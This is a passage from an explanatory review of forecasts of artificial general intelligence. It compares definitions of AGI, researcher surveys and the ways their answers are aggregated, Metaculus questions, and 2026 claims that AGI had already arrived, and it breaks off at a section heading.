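# Forecasting the arrival of artificial general intelligence and preparing for it with "what if AGI?" scenarios

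## What counts as artificial general intelligence, and what a forecast of it says

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, artificial intelligence that can do most or all of the mental work people do. Narrow AI, by contrast, does only one job, such as playing chess or sorting mail. The large language models behind ChatGPT and Claude fit neither description well. They write, program and do mathematics at a level few people reach, but fall well behind people at other things. Whether and when their successors will count as AGI matters to anyone who plans for jobs, schools, tax revenue or security over the coming decades, and estimating the date has become a small field of forecasting.

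Published estimates of when artificial general intelligence will arrive run from 2027 to after 2100, partly because people disagree about the technology and partly because they use the term for several different events. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND that language models mostly drafted and the human authors checked, attributes much of the apparent disagreement to definitions. It adds that people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, still reach very different conclusions. Clearer definitions would therefore not end the dispute, but they are needed to identify what people disagree about.

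### Four definitions

One of the best-known definitions of AGI, from OpenAI's founding charter, is a system that does "most economically valuable work" at or above human level. Sarma and colleagues use a similar definition and concede that it leaves open which tasks qualify and how much counts as "most". For example, a system that could do every office job might meet the definition if work is measured by wages but not if it is measured by number of occupations.

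High-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the target in a series of surveys by the research group AI Impacts, is a much higher bar. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) define it in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They told respondents to ignore tasks where being human is itself the advantage, such as serving on a jury. The label can mislead, because an older survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom used it for a much easier target, machines that can do most professions about as well as a typical person.

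*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) compares AGI with one person instead of a whole workforce. It defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It distinguishes this from what it calls Recursive AI, a system that can carry out the entire cycle of AI research and development without human input and so produce markedly better AI systems. A system could do this and still be unable to do the work of a lawyer or a nurse. Many forecasters care more about the automation of AI research than about AGI itself, because that automation could speed up everything that comes after it.

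The four differ most on things a casual reader would assume they share:

| Definition | Physical work | Cost | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most economically valuable work | Unclear; depends on how one counts work | No condition | "Human level", with no error rate |
| Every task (HLMI) | Yes | Must be cheaper than people | "Better" than people, with no error rate |
| A well-educated adult | No | No condition | Partly; includes tests for invented facts |
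| Automation of AI research | Unclear | No condition | High in effect, since no person steps in |

Only the definition that compares AI to a well-educated adult comes with a score. Hendrycks and colleagues start from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, the model of human abilities behind most modern intelligence tests, and split cognition into ten parts: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning about new problems, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing, and speed. Each part is worth ten points, and a system that scores 100 counts as AGI. OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) scored 27 and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57.

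The profile of scores is more informative than the total. GPT-5 scored all ten points in mathematics and all ten in reading and writing, but none for storing long-term memories. Researchers call such a profile "jagged". According to the same paper, a system with 90 points and no long-term memory would still have a kind of amnesia that severely limited its usefulness. The total also depends on the choice to weight each area equally. Still, outsiders can apply this definition and argue about it, unlike a reported understanding between OpenAI and Microsoft that AGI is an AI able to generate $100 billion in profit. Hendrycks and colleagues object to that profit test on the grounds that the iPhone earns billions without being generally intelligent.

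### Three dates that people confuse

Even with a fixed definition of AGI, its "arrival" can mean three different years. Sarma and colleagues distinguish the year a system with the capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it; the year such systems are in wide use; and the year society visibly changes, in productivity figures, employment or the balance of power between states.

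The gaps between these years can be long. In American manufacturing, productivity gains across the sector came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. Software spreads faster, and ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its launch, though opening an account takes much less work than reorganising a factory. Capable AI might shorten the gaps further by helping people put it to use. Nobody knows how well the electrical precedent applies to AI.

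Computer scientists mostly forecast the first of these years and economists mostly forecast the last, so they often seem to contradict each other when they don't. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right. Which year matters depends on the decision. A capability that helps someone attack a power grid is dangerous as soon as it exists, so security measures have to be planned around the first year. Retraining schemes can adjust as the labour market changes.

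HLMI belongs at the start of this sequence, or slightly before it. Grace and colleagues told respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption". For the individual tasks in the same survey, they defined a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could build a system to do it in under a year, whether or not the laboratory chose to. On that reading, a milestone can be reached before anyone has built the system.

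### The same researchers, 69 years apart

How much the wording matters is plain from the 2023 AI Impacts survey, which drew on 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. One group of them answered about HLMI. Another, smaller group answered about the full automation of labour, which Grace and colleagues define as the point when machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than people. The combined forecasts were:

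| | 10% chance by | 50% chance by |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI (every task) | 2027 | 2047 |
| Full automation of labour (every occupation) | 2037 | 2116 |

This is odd because an occupation is a bundle of tasks. Machines that can do every task should therefore be able to do every occupation, so the second date should be no later than the first. The gap between the two medians was more than sixty years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys as well.

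Grace and colleagues do not know the cause but suggest several possibilities. Only the HLMI question included the assumption that science continues without major disruption. The people who answered about occupations had first considered particular ones, including surgeon and truck driver, and had named a job they expected to be among the last automated, which may have made full automation seem further off. Some may have thought of physical work only when they read "occupations", or may have answered about adoption despite being instructed not to. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of forecasts by the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours, suggests that respondents may also have imagined people keeping a few jobs, such as the priesthood, or may not have been thinking carefully.

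Whichever it is, "AI researchers expect AGI in 2047" is a poor summary of what these people believe, because the same group gave a date 69 years later for what looks like nearly the same question. Anyone who quotes one of the two dates should also quote the other or explain why it doesn't apply.

### Reading a forecast

A forecast of AGI spreads probability over many years. The single year quoted in headlines is usually the median, the year by which the forecaster gives AGI a 50% chance of having arrived. The other 50% covers later years and may include the possibility that AGI never arrives. The 10% and 90% years are defined in the same way, and the further apart they are, the less sure the forecaster is about the timing. Two forecasters can share a median of 2040 but differ greatly in how surprised they would be if AGI arrived by 2030.

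A forecast's median is the year by which arrival has a 50% chance, which can differ from the most likely year of arrival. The HLMI forecast gives 10% by 2027 and 50% by 2047, and 80,000 Hours puts its 25% point at about 2032. About 15 percentage points therefore fall in the five years from 2027 to 2032, or 3 points a year. The next 25 points take fifteen years, or fewer than 2 points a year. So the chance that HLMI arrives in 2047 itself is only a percent or two, and the most likely individual years come well before the median. This happens whenever a forecast has a long tail into the distant future.

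The group gave HLMI roughly one chance in six of arriving by 2029, so an arrival by then would not by itself have refuted the forecast. Similarly, a decade without AGI would be weak evidence against a forecaster whose median is 2033. Judging how good forecasters are takes many forecasts.

In February 2026, forecasters on the website Metaculus, which has its own criteria for AGI, gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033. The researchers' forecast for HLMI takes fifteen years to rise from 25% to 50%, compared with four years on Metaculus. The two groups therefore differ in how sure they are of the timing as well as in how soon they expect it, though they are forecasting different things.

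Many forecasts also carry a condition. A conditional forecast holds only if some stated assumption does, as with the HLMI question's assumption that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". To get from there to a plain forecast one has to put the missing cases back in:

P(HLMI by 2047) = P(HLMI by 2047 if no disruption) × P(no disruption) + P(HLMI by 2047 if disruption) × P(disruption)

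As a hypothetical example, suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that a war or something else disrupts science, and that HLMI would then have only a 20% chance of arriving by 2047. The survey's 50%, which assumes no such disruption, becomes 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.44, and the median moves past 2047. Forecasters often leave this kind of condition unstated, but Sarma and colleagues say that most of their analysis assumes investment and progress continue, at whatever rate, and they set aside the case of a long stagnation.

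They also recommend a more useful kind of condition, based on a choice, such as asking for the date with and without a particular treaty or level of investment. Comparing the two dates can help an official decide what to do, while a 20% chance of some event gives little indication of whether a given policy would change it.

### Claims that AGI is already here

By late 2026 some prominent people held that AGI was already here. At the launch of OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, the company's president, Greg Brockman, said that people might look back and date the creation of AGI to "about this time", according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. Three days later Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia, declared that AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man gave a definition, a test or a threshold,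 and that no generally accepted test exists.

The most striking evidence for them was a score on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small puzzle games without instructions, in which players have to explore, work out the goal and then reach it. People with no preparation can solve all the games. When the nonprofit ARC Prize released the test in March 2026, no leading model reached 1%, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. The scores are so low partly because the test squares the ratio of human moves to machine moves, so a model that takes 100 moves where a person takes 10 earns 1% for that level rather than 10%.

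ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the new model scored 62.7% on ARC Prize's standard set-up, where a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. It scored 99.9% on a set-up that preserves the model's internal reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* counts the difference against OpenAI's claim (a "harness" is the software around a model). That seems too strong. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* records that François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, had already accepted in July that general-purpose settings open to every customer are fair, so long as the tester reports them along with the cost. The lower figure, itself an enormous gain in six months, is the right one for comparing models, and the higher one shows what Astra can do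 with better memory management.

Neither figure settles whether Astra is AGI, and ARC Prize does not claim that it is. ARC Prize defines AGI as a system that can learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and a perfect score on closed, predictable puzzles does not show that a system can do this in the open world. ARC Prize's president, Greg Kamradt, was careful in OpenAI's launch announcement to credit Astra with "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark". Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the field, was more skeptical. He and the policy researcher Miles Brundage had earlier proposed ten varied tasks, with eight successes as strong evidence of generality. Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada* reports Marcus's estimate that Astra might manage one or two.

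In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, defines AGI as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that can be done on a computer. He says this excludes the physical world, dealing with other people, and most actual jobs. By that standard, he calls Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI. It produced an original economics paper with under an hour of his time. On first read, he rated the paper above what he would expect from second-year doctoral students. It was 182 pages long because the model answered every criticism with a new analysis and never cut anything. No human had fully checked the results.

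On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a researcher at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) describes the proof as machine-verified. Two days later, Elon Musk wrote that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond people in virtually every domain, had undeniably arrived. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, replied that there is still no car that can drive itself in all conditions, while most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours of practice, according to El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI*.

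LeCun's point shows that HLMI, which covers every task, has not arrived, but it has almost no bearing on Mollick's definition, which excludes driving. The proof doesn't show that AI research or mathematics can run without people either, because in VentureBeat's account human researchers still set the agenda and supplied the initial strategies. So by the end of November 2026, AGI had not arrived under the demanding definitions and was arguably close under a computer-only one. There is no way to tell whether it had arrived under Brockman's and Huang's definitions.

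### A checklist for a well-posed question

Before giving or using a date for AGI, it is worth getting an answer to each of these:

1. Capability. Which tasks, compared with whom, and must one system do them all? In September OpenAI also disclosed a proposed solution to a famous problem about fluid flow, but a different, unreleased model had found it, so it was no evidence about Astra. It also matters whether the system may wait for instructions. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a framework for judging AGI claims, faults the well-educated-adult definition for leaving that open.
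2. Reliability. How often must it succeed, and does a person check the output? A system that gets half its tasks right is an assistant.
3. Cost. Must it be cheaper than a person? Astra's run at 62.7% cost about $26,000, for games that untrained people can solve.
4. Physical tasks. Are they in or out? Of the six items this one probably moves the date most at present.
5. Who judges. The developer, an outside panel, or the written rules of a forecasting site? Brockman left it to users to decide whether Astra qualifies.
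6. By when. Which year, on what conditions, and is it the year the system exists, the year it is in wide use, or the year society changes?

A question that passes might read: "By 31 December 2035, will a single AI system, given only the instructions a new employee would get, complete at least 95% of a fixed list of 500 office tasks to the standard of an experienced worker and for less than that worker's pay, as judged by a panel independent of its developer?" The wording is clumsy, and a forecast about electricians' work would need a different question. But if two people put the probability at 20% and 70%, they disagree about a defined outcome, and in 2036 they can find out whose forecast was closer.

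## Surveying AI researchers

The people who build AI are an obvious group to ask when it will match human workers. AI Impacts, the research group behind the HLMI question, has asked them four times since 2016, in almost identical words. The latest results, AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, came out in September 2026. Over the four surveys, the year by which the combined answers give HLMI a 50% chance has moved almost two decades closer:

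| Answers collected | Respondents | 50% chance of HLMI by |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 |

The newest date comes from *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the results in the Hungarian business outlet Portfolio. The article also gives 2098 for the full automation of labour, so the odd gap between the answers to the two questions has narrowed to 56 years.

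Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, and her colleagues calculate the headline years of 2047 and 2042 from thousands of separate answers, so no respondent need have given either year. Some choices in the calculation move the date by ten years or more.

### Who gets an invitation and who replies

For their 2023 survey, Grace's team counted as an AI researcher anyone who had published in the previous year at any of six leading venues, five conferences and a journal. They found contact details for around 20,000 of these researchers and wrote to each individually, instead of posting a link that enthusiasts could pass around. They offered payment and sent many reminders, and 15% took part. The median respondent had worked in their area of AI for five years.

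The December 2024 survey was sent to 19,874 addresses and got 2,052 replies, or about 10%. Removing replies from people who had been invited by mistake left 1,580.

Choosing researchers by their publications is transparent, but it can miss people at the leading AI companies, which publish less and less at these venues. Portfolio reports that the survey team thinks these researchers are probably under-represented. They see the newest models first. Including more of them would probably make the forecast date earlier, since company leaders expect much faster progress than the median expert on LEAP, a standing panel of forecasters. But the leaders have products to sell, and their staff may be more cautious.

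Grace's team gives each person only some of the questions, to keep the survey to about 15 minutes. In 2023, 1,714 people answered about HLMI and 774 about the full automation of labour. The questions are assigned at random, so these smaller groups should still resemble the respondents as a whole.

### Naming a year or naming a probability

A survey can fix the probability and ask for the year, or fix the year and ask for the probability. In 2023, half the respondents estimated how many years it would take to reach a 10%, 50% and 90% chance that HLMI had arrived. The other half estimated the chance that it would arrive within 10, 20 and 40 years.

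Grace and colleagues found that the answers depended on the wording of the question. People asked to name years put the 50% point 17 years away, in about 2040, while people asked to name probabilities put it 34 years away, in about 2057. Someone with a settled view would give matching answers to both wordings. Earlier surveys had shown the same effect. The team doesn't know which wording is more accurate, so it gives the two equal weight, which produces the estimate of 2047.

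Wording matters less for comparisons over time, because each survey mixes the two wordings in the same way. In 2022 the combined forecast for HLMI was 37 years away. A year later, the forecast was only 34 years away even with the wording that produces later dates. The 2023 survey also drew on six venues instead of two, but Grace and colleagues found that this had no notable effect on opinion. So AI researchers did come to expect HLMI sooner in the year of ChatGPT and GPT-4, regardless of how accurate their dates are.

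Their forecasts for particular tasks hardly changed. For the 32 tasks included in both surveys, the 50% year moved one year earlier on average, though for 11 of them it moved later. These dates had less room to shift because respondents expected most of the tasks within a decade. Even so, the date for every task (HLMI) changed by thirteen years, and this difference suggests that respondents based their HLMI answers more on a general impression of progress than on a tally of what machines still can't do.

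### From three answers to a curve

Each respondent supplies three points. In the 2023 survey, those who named years gave median answers of 5 years for a 10% chance of HLMI, 20 years for 50% and 50 years for 90%. To combine answers about different years and probabilities, Grace's team estimates what each respondent would have said about every other year. They fit a gamma distribution to each person's answers, which is a smooth curve that climbs from 0% towards 100% and whose shape depends on two numbers. A curve with only two adjustable numbers usually can't match all three points exactly, so it partly misrepresents many respondents.

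*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reanalyses the 2023 data and finds that the fitted curves differ greatly from some respondents' answers. One person gave a milestone a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave it 99.98%, which cut the chance of it taking longer from one in ten to one in 5,000. This happened because the original analysis measured fit by squaring the gaps between probabilities. That method treats a five-point gap near 99% the same as one near 50%, although near 99% it is a much bigger difference of opinion.

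Adamczewski replaced the gamma curves with flexible ones that pass through all three points. This barely changed the combined forecast. The worst misfits were always at the 10% or 90% point, so they had little effect on the median.

### Averaging the curves or following the middle respondent

The method of combining the curves matters far more. Averaging people's years doesn't work, because a few respondents give enormous numbers. In 2023 the mean answer for a 50% chance of HLMI was 1,310 years, while the median was 20. Grace's team therefore averages probabilities. For each calendar year, they take the mean of the probabilities that respondents' curves give for HLMI by then. The main alternative is to take the median of those probabilities.

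Suppose three invented respondents answer in 2025, and straight lines join each person's points:

| | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by | Chance by 2056 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2027 | 2032 | 2072 | 74% |
| Ben | 2030 | 2045 | 2085 | 61% |
| Carla | 2050 | 2090 | 2170 | 16% |

Ben's forecast is in the middle, so the median method gives 2045. But the average of the three curves in 2045 is only about 40%, because Ana is at 63%, Ben at 50% and Carla at 8%, and it doesn't pass 50% until 2056. The headline year can therefore be 2045 or 2056 depending on how the same three forecasts are combined, which newspaper reports are unlikely to mention.

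The average is also more sensitive than the median to Carla's answers. If she decided that HLMI would never arrive, the averaged curve wouldn't reach 50% until 2064, while the median method would still give 2045. Her original answers also keep the average below 90% until at least 2130, even if the other two are certain by then, whereas Ben reaches 90% in 2085.

Adamczewski found this pattern throughout the real data. Compared with the average, the median gives a lower chance in the early years and a higher one later, so the forecast looks more confident. The extreme case is the full automation of labour, where the averaged curve doesn't reach 80% until 2843. Most respondents' curves are near certainty by 2500, but a minority with low probabilities still holds the average down.

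The geometric mean of odds is more sensitive to extreme confidence than the ordinary average. Suppose one person says 10% and another says 1%. The ordinary average is 5.5%, and the geometric mean of odds is about 3.2%. If the second person says 0.1% instead, the ordinary average falls only to 5.05%, but the geometric mean of odds falls to about 1.0%. Adamczewski sees the appeal of this method but couldn't use it for his headline result, because many of the fitted curves give values indistinguishable from 0% or 100%, and one of those is enough to pull the whole result toward that extreme.

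His own preferred analysis takes medians and merges the answers about tasks with the answers about occupations, so that there is a single headline result and less room for picking the convenient one. The two analyses compare as follows:

| | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI only, average of curves | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Tasks and occupations merged, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

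Treating 2073 as a correction of 2047 would be a mistake, because part of the difference comes from mixing in the occupation answers, which changes the question. Adamczewski also has "very low" confidence that medians are an improvement. Averaging makes sense for readers who think any of the respondents might be right, while the median suits those who suspect that the extreme answers are careless.

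A single year doesn't show how much the respondents disagree. On the merged question, a quarter of them gave automation by 2048 a chance below 1%, and another quarter gave it more than 60%. Few respondents seem aware of the extent of this disagreement. When Grace and colleagues asked people how far they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about the timing of HLMI, only 10% answered "a lot". Adamczewski would prefer that people quote both a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103.

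### Asking a different crowd

A survey's result depends at least as much on who answers as on the arithmetic. People who work on the dangers of advanced AI, for example, give much earlier dates than conference authors do. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes a small circle of nonprofits that used to place their worst fears perhaps a decade away and now place them in the next few years. Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the writing of the scenario *AI 2027*, said in the autumn of 2026 that an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, would apparently come in 2027 after all. That is fifteen years before the survey's latest date, although HLMI is a different event.

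People who expect dangerous AI soon are more likely to take a job in AI safety, so a poll of the field would partly measure who joins it. People in the field also talk to each other, and two of the three people Mother Jones quotes at the start of its article are married to each other. Agreement within the field is therefore weaker evidence than the same number of independent opinions would be.

The same selection affects answers about risk. Palisade Research, a nonprofit, filmed interviews with current and former staff of leading AI companies. It found them through its own contacts and acknowledges that members of safety teams are over-represented. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that one interviewee, Geoffrey Irving, put the chance of human extinction at about half. Another, Neel Nanda, said at least 10%. In the December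 2024 survey, the median estimate of the chance of extinction or a similarly severe and lasting loss of human power was 10%.

The safety community may still be right. Its members have usually thought about the question for longer than the average conference author, and recent events have fit early forecasts better than late ones. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored several groups' forecasts against events in the 18 months to October 2026 and found that AI experts had predicted progress that was too slow. The heads of AI companies, who have an obvious interest in sounding optimistic, had predicted progress that was only a little too fast.

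A more recent poll also gives earlier dates than the AI Impacts series. In the first nine days of October 2026, the news site Cybernews questioned 103 people who had written or contributed to AI papers, including papers that had not been peer reviewed. It defined AGI as a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22.3% thought such a system already existed, 24.3% expected one within two years and 19.4% in three to five. Together, about two-thirds thought AGI already existed or expected it by 2031. The definition is easier to meet than HLMI, the respondents had seen almost two more years of progress, and they may have differed in other ways from those in the AI Impacts surveys. A sample of 103 is probably too small to separate the effects of these differences.

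Surveys that ask how AGI will come about should be treated separately from those that ask when. In 2025 a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scholarly society, reported that 76% of its 475 respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to yield AGI. This result does not necessarily imply a late arrival, because the question was about the methods in use at the time and did not ask for a date.

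In the Cybernews poll, 52.4% of respondents said that AGI would take a fundamental breakthrough, and two-thirds thought AGI was already here or at most five years off. At least 18% must therefore have held both views, and some of them presumably expect the breakthrough soon. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that 69.6% thought superintelligence would require a breakthrough.

### How far to trust the answers

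Most people AI Impacts invites to its surveys don't reply. A commenter on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), which summarizes the 2023 results, objected that researchers who aren't worried about AI may never have opened the survey and would have answered differently.

In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace responds that a response rate of around 10% is what one would expect for a mailing to more than 20,000 people, and that a comparable survey of AI researchers got 4%. The 2023 invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so few people could have known that there would be questions about extinction. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end, so few could have quit in protest. She also found that respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines had a median estimate of 5% for the chance of extinction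 or a similar disaster, the same as for all respondents.

This last check is strong evidence against the claim that worried people inflated the risk figures, but it supports the dates less well, because people can agree about the risk and still disagree about the timing. Demographic evidence is more relevant to the dates. Grace and colleagues looked up details of people who had not replied and report that most groups responded at similar rates. One exception was people who took their first degree in Asia, who were 84% as likely to reply as the average invitee. They also expected HLMI eleven years earlier than the other respondents did, so a perfectly representative sample would have given a slightly earlier date. Demographic checks can't detect a difference in attitude between two researchers of the same sex, region and career.

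The respondents' skill as forecasters is harder to defend. Grace and colleagues concede that the respondents are experts in AI research, not in forecasting. The blogger thezvi, in *AI Impacts Survey*, suspects from the gap between their two dates that they avoided thinking too hard about the question. The round numbers given in the 2016 survey fit that suspicion. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports median answers for the full automation of labour of 50 years for a 10% chance, 100 years for 50% and 200 years for 90%. The 2023 respondents' estimate of 27 years until AI could solve long-standing problems in mathematics already looks too long.

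Grace replies that governments bet on guesses about the future whether or not anyone writes them down. She argues that without a trustworthy model, the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the unstated guesses of whoever has to decide. She also says that there is little reason to think the forecasts are highly reliable and that people should treat them as rough estimates. Her argument is a good reason to run the survey, but not to plan around 2042 in particular.

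The answers are also old. AI Impacts published the 2023 results about three months after collecting them, but took 21 months to publish the December 2024 results. The respondents behind the 2042 date had not seen GPT-5 or GPT-6 Astra. The date moved five years earlier in the fourteen months between the last two surveys, and if Todd is right that experts have underestimated progress since, a new survey would probably move it earlier again, though no one knows by how much. An accurate way to quote the result is that in December 2024 a sample of published AI researchers gave HLMI a 50% chance of being feasible by 2042.

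## Asking forecasters, markets and the public

Unlike surveys of researchers, forecasting websites and prediction markets reward people for being right and let them revise their forecasts on any day. On a prediction market, people can make money by correcting a price that looks wrong. But each question must specify in advance exactly what will count as AGI, and the best-known questions use criteria that few people would choose today.

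### How Metaculus combines forecasts

Anyone can forecast on Metaculus. On a question about a date, each participant enters a probability curve over future years. The site averages everyone's latest curve, giving newer ones more weight, and takes the median date from the resulting curve, called the Community Prediction. As with AI Impacts' averaged curves, a minority who expect AGI very late can make that date later.

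Metaculus tracks how well forecasters do with a scoring system, which gives them a reason to return and update their forecasts, as The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* explains. Scores are based on the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened, so exaggerating lowers the expected score. If a forecaster believes an event is 70% likely and enters 70%, her expected score is 0.7 × ln 0.7 + 0.3 × ln 0.3 = −0.61. If she enters 90%, it falls to 0.7 × ln 0.9 + 0.3 × ln 0.1 = −0.76. This incentive is weak for AGI because nobody gets a score until the question resolves, and the stricter of the site's two AGI questions can stay open until 2199.

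The professional forecasters Metaculus employs also outperform its crowd. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes a comparison in which AI systems had come close to the crowd's Community Prediction by May 2026 but were still far behind the professionals.

### What the two questions require

The easier question dates from January 2020, when Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, asked for the date of a single system that can do all of the following:

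- pass a Turing test, in which judges try to tell a machine from a person by conversation, of the kind that would have won a contest called the Loebner Silver Prize;
- score at least 90% on a test of working out what an ambiguous pronoun refers to;
- match the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, from images of the pages and after training on fewer than ten SAT papers;
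- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* and explore all 24 rooms in under 100 hours of play.

Two of these depend on things other than ability. Leading models have almost certainly trained on more than ten SAT papers, and their developers don't publish lists of their training data. In the Turing test, a judge can ask for something that the developer forbids, and the model's polite refusal would reveal that it is a machine, so a company would have to want to build a convincing impostor.

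The stricter question is about the "first general AI system". Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of it on a market that uses play money, sets out the criteria in full. Again one system must do everything:

- pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which the judges ask difficult questions designed to expose it;
- control a robot that can put together a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4, or something equivalent, from ordinary instructions;
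- get at least 75% on every subject, and 90% on average, in a broad test of expert knowledge;
- solve 90% of interview-level programming problems from a set called APPS, with only one answer allowed per problem.

The system must also be more than a bundle of specialised parts. For example, it should be able to report its progress while it builds the model Ferrari. The question can resolve through a direct demonstration, a confident and credible statement by the developer that an existing system qualifies, or a majority vote of the question's author and two AI experts he picks. Because the developer's statement is enough, Metaculus could record the arrival of general AI without anyone having seen the system build the car.

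80,000 Hours considers these criteria both too strict and too loose. An AI that did every office job would fail if it couldn't build the car, because robotics lags behind. But an AI could pass and still be unable to do most remote jobs, because the criteria include no long projects or original scientific work. For someone planning for office automation, the car probably makes the Metaculus date too late and the missing long projects make it too early, so they can't simply treat the date as one or the other.

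### The medians since 2020

| Date of reading | Weakly general AI | First general AI system | Middle half of the forecast for the first general AI system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | about 2051 | about 2070 | |
| 2023 | January 2026 | | |
| February 2025 | | April 2030 | October 2026 to April 2038 |
| October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 | October 2028 to June 2045 |
| February 2026 | | 2033 | |
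| June 2026 | June 2028 | February 2033 | March 2029 to June 2041 |
| July 2026 | August 2028 | October 2032 | |
| October 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 | March 2028 to October 2036 |

Most of the fall came before 2025, and since then the date has moved in both directions. The median forecast on Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) was April 2030 in February 2025, soon after OpenAI introduced its first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. By October 2025 the median had moved three years later. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* (2026) describes the same swing across the whole field, with forecasters in late 2025 expecting AGI later than they had before reasoning models existed.

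The Metaculus median then moved earlier again. It was still February 2033 in June 2026, but by 26 October it was 8 November 2030. The release of GPT-6 Astra between those dates may explain much of the change. The median is still seven months later than it was in February 2025. The spread has changed more since then, with the middle half of the forecast narrowing from about eleven and a half years to about eight and a half.

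The forecast has swung by two or three years within a few months, which suggests that it follows the latest news closely. Giving extra weight to recent entries makes it even more responsive. For planning, the range over the past two years, 2030 to 2033, is a fairer summary of this crowd's view than the latest forecast.

The site's forecasts are also inconsistent with each other. A separate question gives a median of 28 months between weakly general AI and the first superintelligence. Adding that to September 2027 gives January 2030, ten months before the median for the first general AI system. Medians can't strictly be added like this, and only 357 people answered the superintelligence question, against about 1,900 for the other. Still, it is hard to see how superintelligence could come first, unless it couldn't meet the general AI question's requirement to build a model car.

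### Smaller groups with a record

80,000 Hours suspects that Metaculus attracts people who are unusually interested in AI. One alternative is to pick forecasters by their record. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, 33 superforecasters answered a question much like Metaculus's stricter one. They had proved accurate on short-range questions, mostly about geopolitics, and their median forecast was a 25% chance of AGI by 2048.

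In January 2023, the forecasting group Samotsvety (2023) published much earlier dates, giving AGI a 31% chance by 2030, 50% by 2041 and 63% by 2050. The eight members who took part gave probabilities of 20%, 23%, 26%, 28%, 33%, 35%, 39% and 40% for 2030. Their ordinary average is just over 30%, and the geometric mean of odds is 30%. Because the members agreed so closely, the choice of method hardly matters here, whereas it moved the AI researchers' date by a decade or more.

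Six of the group's eight members gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by some year between 2034 and 2039, and the other two chose 2050 and 2060. The average of the eight years is 2041, and the median is 2038. The average year for a 90% chance is 2164, but this excludes two members who could not name a year. Both thought there was a 10–20% chance that AGI would never arrive because some other catastrophe would happen first.

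Samotsvety defined AGI only by a Turing test, against a person from the most knowledgeable 5% of the population who could consult experts, and told its members to follow the spirit of the definition. Metaculus's definition also requires a robot, so 80,000 Hours is wrong to list the two as the same. Samotsvety's members also thought that AGI by 2030 would be roughly 20% more likely if there were no conflict over Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made.

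Samotsvety's forecasters had spent weeks discussing AI risk and had tried the latest systems, which could have made their forecasts better informed than the tournament's. But the group notes that people who find AI important may also have been more likely to take part, and that its track record comes mostly from questions that resolve within a year. Its estimate also predates GPT-4, so it is now more useful as an example of method than as a predicted date.

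### The same questions for three groups

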